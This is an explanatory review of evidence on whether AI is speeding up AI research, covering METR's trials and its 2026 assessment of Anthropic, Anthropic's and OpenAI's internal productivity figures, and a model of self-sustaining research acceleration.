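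The trial was small, and people who know a project thoroughly probably gain the least from an assistant. The tools were also much weaker than today's. The gap between how fast people thought they were working and how fast they actually worked still matters, because most later figures come from asking people. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the comparison left out work where AI probably helped most. METR thought the speed-up had grown but could not say by how much.

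Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in METR's 2026 survey estimated their own gain from AI at between 1.4 and two times. Staff at AI companies give higher figures, but METR (2026) considered one such staff survey weak evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are generally hard to get. METR also thought the risk report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

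### The companies' own figures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most measurements. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark with feedback from Karnofsky, reports internal data. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses early 2023 as the baseline for the eightfold rise, but this makes little difference because output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024.

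Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure is almost certainly too high as a measure of productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

Commenters on a LessWrong post by METR's Thomas Kwa discussed how to infer productivity from an increase in code. If engineers used to spend half their time coding and no amount of code could replace the rest of their work, even instant coding would only double the projects they finish and the code they write. An eightfold rise in code means either that these assumptions are wrong or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. If coding and other work can partly replace each other, so that engineers keep splitting their time equally, eight times as much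 code would make them about 2.8 times as productive.

In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic research employees estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate such gains.

It also published results from tests that don't depend on what staff believe about themselves.

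| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
| Succeeding at the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) | Claude judged whether each session succeeded |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher did | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had taken a detour |

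The first test shows the clearest gain, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the same code. But it measures the kind of work that suits AI best, with a fixed goal and an automatic score. The third test comes closer to research judgement, with the serious caveat that Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, where the researcher had already made a strong choice. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% as evidence for acceleration but leave out the 20% result.

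In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that other automated research could also fail to transfer cleanly.

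Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) reached a less favourable result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both resulting studies. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but the judges knew the questions well, which makes this a harder test than one that Chan and colleagues cite, in which an automated system's paper passed peer review at a workshop.

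### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without humans (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 2026). At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

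By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) both put Claude's share at under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. These figures are consistent if the share reached 1% around March, and either way it rose at least 26-fold within half a year.

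The index's fast rise probably reflects the scale as much as the research. If a new model lets many tasks move from close direction to general supervision at about the same time, the index jumps, even if each task gets only a little faster. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI judge AI's work is risky.

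The share of research that AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work entirely and could not substitute for people on the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, since supervising AI takes time, or larger, since AI also helps with most of the other tasks.

OpenAI has made similar claims. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), OpenAI also reports strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July report that the share of its research computing used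 to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, and it measures how much computing OpenAI uses for AI labour rather than what it gets back. But a company short of chips would hardly increase this use so much unless it valued the results.

Some readers of the June figures saw marketing in them. DeepLearning.AI's summary quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who found "some marketing" along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Matthew Barnett pointed again to shortages of data and compute. Several others noted that agents that carry out engineers' requests are still far from running the whole effort. Companies raising money have a motive to publish such figures, but outsiders increasingly examine the data behind them, which limits how freely the companies can choose them.

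### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used published figures to estimate whether AI's help with research was already enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

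Their test multiplies three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

1. The first is the return to research effort, r. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year and research effort also about threefold, so they take r to be 1.
2. The second is how much a gain in efficiency raises the index. Models trained with 2.7 times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency does the same. A doubling is then worth about 4.5 points.
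3. The third is how much each extra point raises research effort. Almost no direct evidence exists for this one, so they ask how large it would have to be.

With the first two values, the third must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Because r is 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles for progress to keep its pace. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, and at about 15% each, those points roughly double research effort. If each point adds less, effort rises too little and progress slows.

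Cunningham and colleagues measure how close AI is to this level starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates of AI's benefit to engineers at that time were not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since claimed a fourfold gain. That is about 9% a point, well below 15%. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 47%. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

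In METR's notes on the paper, co-authors Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Each of the calibration's inputs is open to doubt.

| Input | Value used | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Threefold a year | Other estimates range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all methods combined |
| Growth of research effort | Threefold a year | It leaves out the fast-growing use of AI labour, and companies don't publish how they divide their spending |
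| Index points gained from efficiency | 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain | It assumes that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect, which may fail if algorithmic gains depend on scale |
| Gain in research effort per point | About 9% | It comes from a staff poll that probably gave too high a figure |

A different figure in the first row could reverse the conclusion. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year while research effort grew threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest for pretraining at the largest scale, the threshold rises to about 18%. Faster growth in research effort would also raise the threshold, to about 31% if AI labour meant that effort was growing ninefold a year instead of threefold.

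The last row, by contrast, is probably too high, because the poll asked about people's own output and people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of one-third, making people four times as productive raises research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The 1.4- to twofold gains in METR's survey would give 2–4% per point even if all research effort rose as much as people's own output. The estimate also mixes two models, since the fourfold claim is about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

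The more important weakness is that 9% is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more to research productivity as models improve, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest points may therefore have added much more than the first few. Their result is fair evidence that progress had not sustained its own acceleration over the period as a whole, but weak evidence about the next model. In their notes, Whitfill and Cunningham say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

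### What the companies could publish

Most of these doubts would shrink if AI companies released figures they already have or could easily collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the following.

- The compute used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing.
- Spending on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research, year by year, with staff numbers split by seniority and by role. Nobody outside the companies has usable data on what they spend on AI labour.
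- The share of technical advances that AI produces, and how well agents do on real training problems instead of benchmark questions.
- A randomised trial of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. Existing surveys compare using AI with not using it, but the calibration needs the effect of one more point of ability.
- Evidence on whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute. The best source would be an experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, but it would be expensive. A cheap substitute would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

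Anthropic's September post partly meets these requests by estimating how much of the work AI leads. It also reports that about 6% of the compute for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, but this doesn't help to estimate how the rest was divided between experiments and AI labour.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. In its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that card's estimate as at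 least 1.5 times the pace without AI. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times.

On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first detailed view from outside. METR's researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results for unreleased models, and had interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to three times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models.

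METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but regards that share as very uncertain. If compute supplied half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and kept growing at its old rate, a 1.9-fold overall pace would require software to improve about 2.8 times as fast as before. This is already within the range of 2 to 32 that they gave for the initial speed-up after full automation, although people at Anthropic still lead most of the work.

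That makes the result more striking than a doubling sounds, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. While AI helped with the research, Anthropic was also training on more compute, which also made the models better at research. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue with compute held fixed, but METR's measurement covers a period when compute was growing.

The Indian Express also reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had estimated a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, doubling research effort would pass the threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But METR treats these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up employees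 doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

METR also gave reasons its main estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in general ability, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Automating more of the research could instead speed up progress further. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times while doing the work and had little confidence in this conclusion.

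Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports METR's judgement that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reasons to impress investors and to avoid alarming regulators.

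Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation of the trend puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. This relies on one year of faster progress at one company and assumes that the hardest parts of research will be automated as quickly as the easy ones. The interviews at Anthropic support a more limited reading. Staff told METR that they make progress mainly with AI's assistance and that AI contributes little entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

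Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day the assessment came out. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of its conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, arguing that the redacted details could help others move faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress within weeks.
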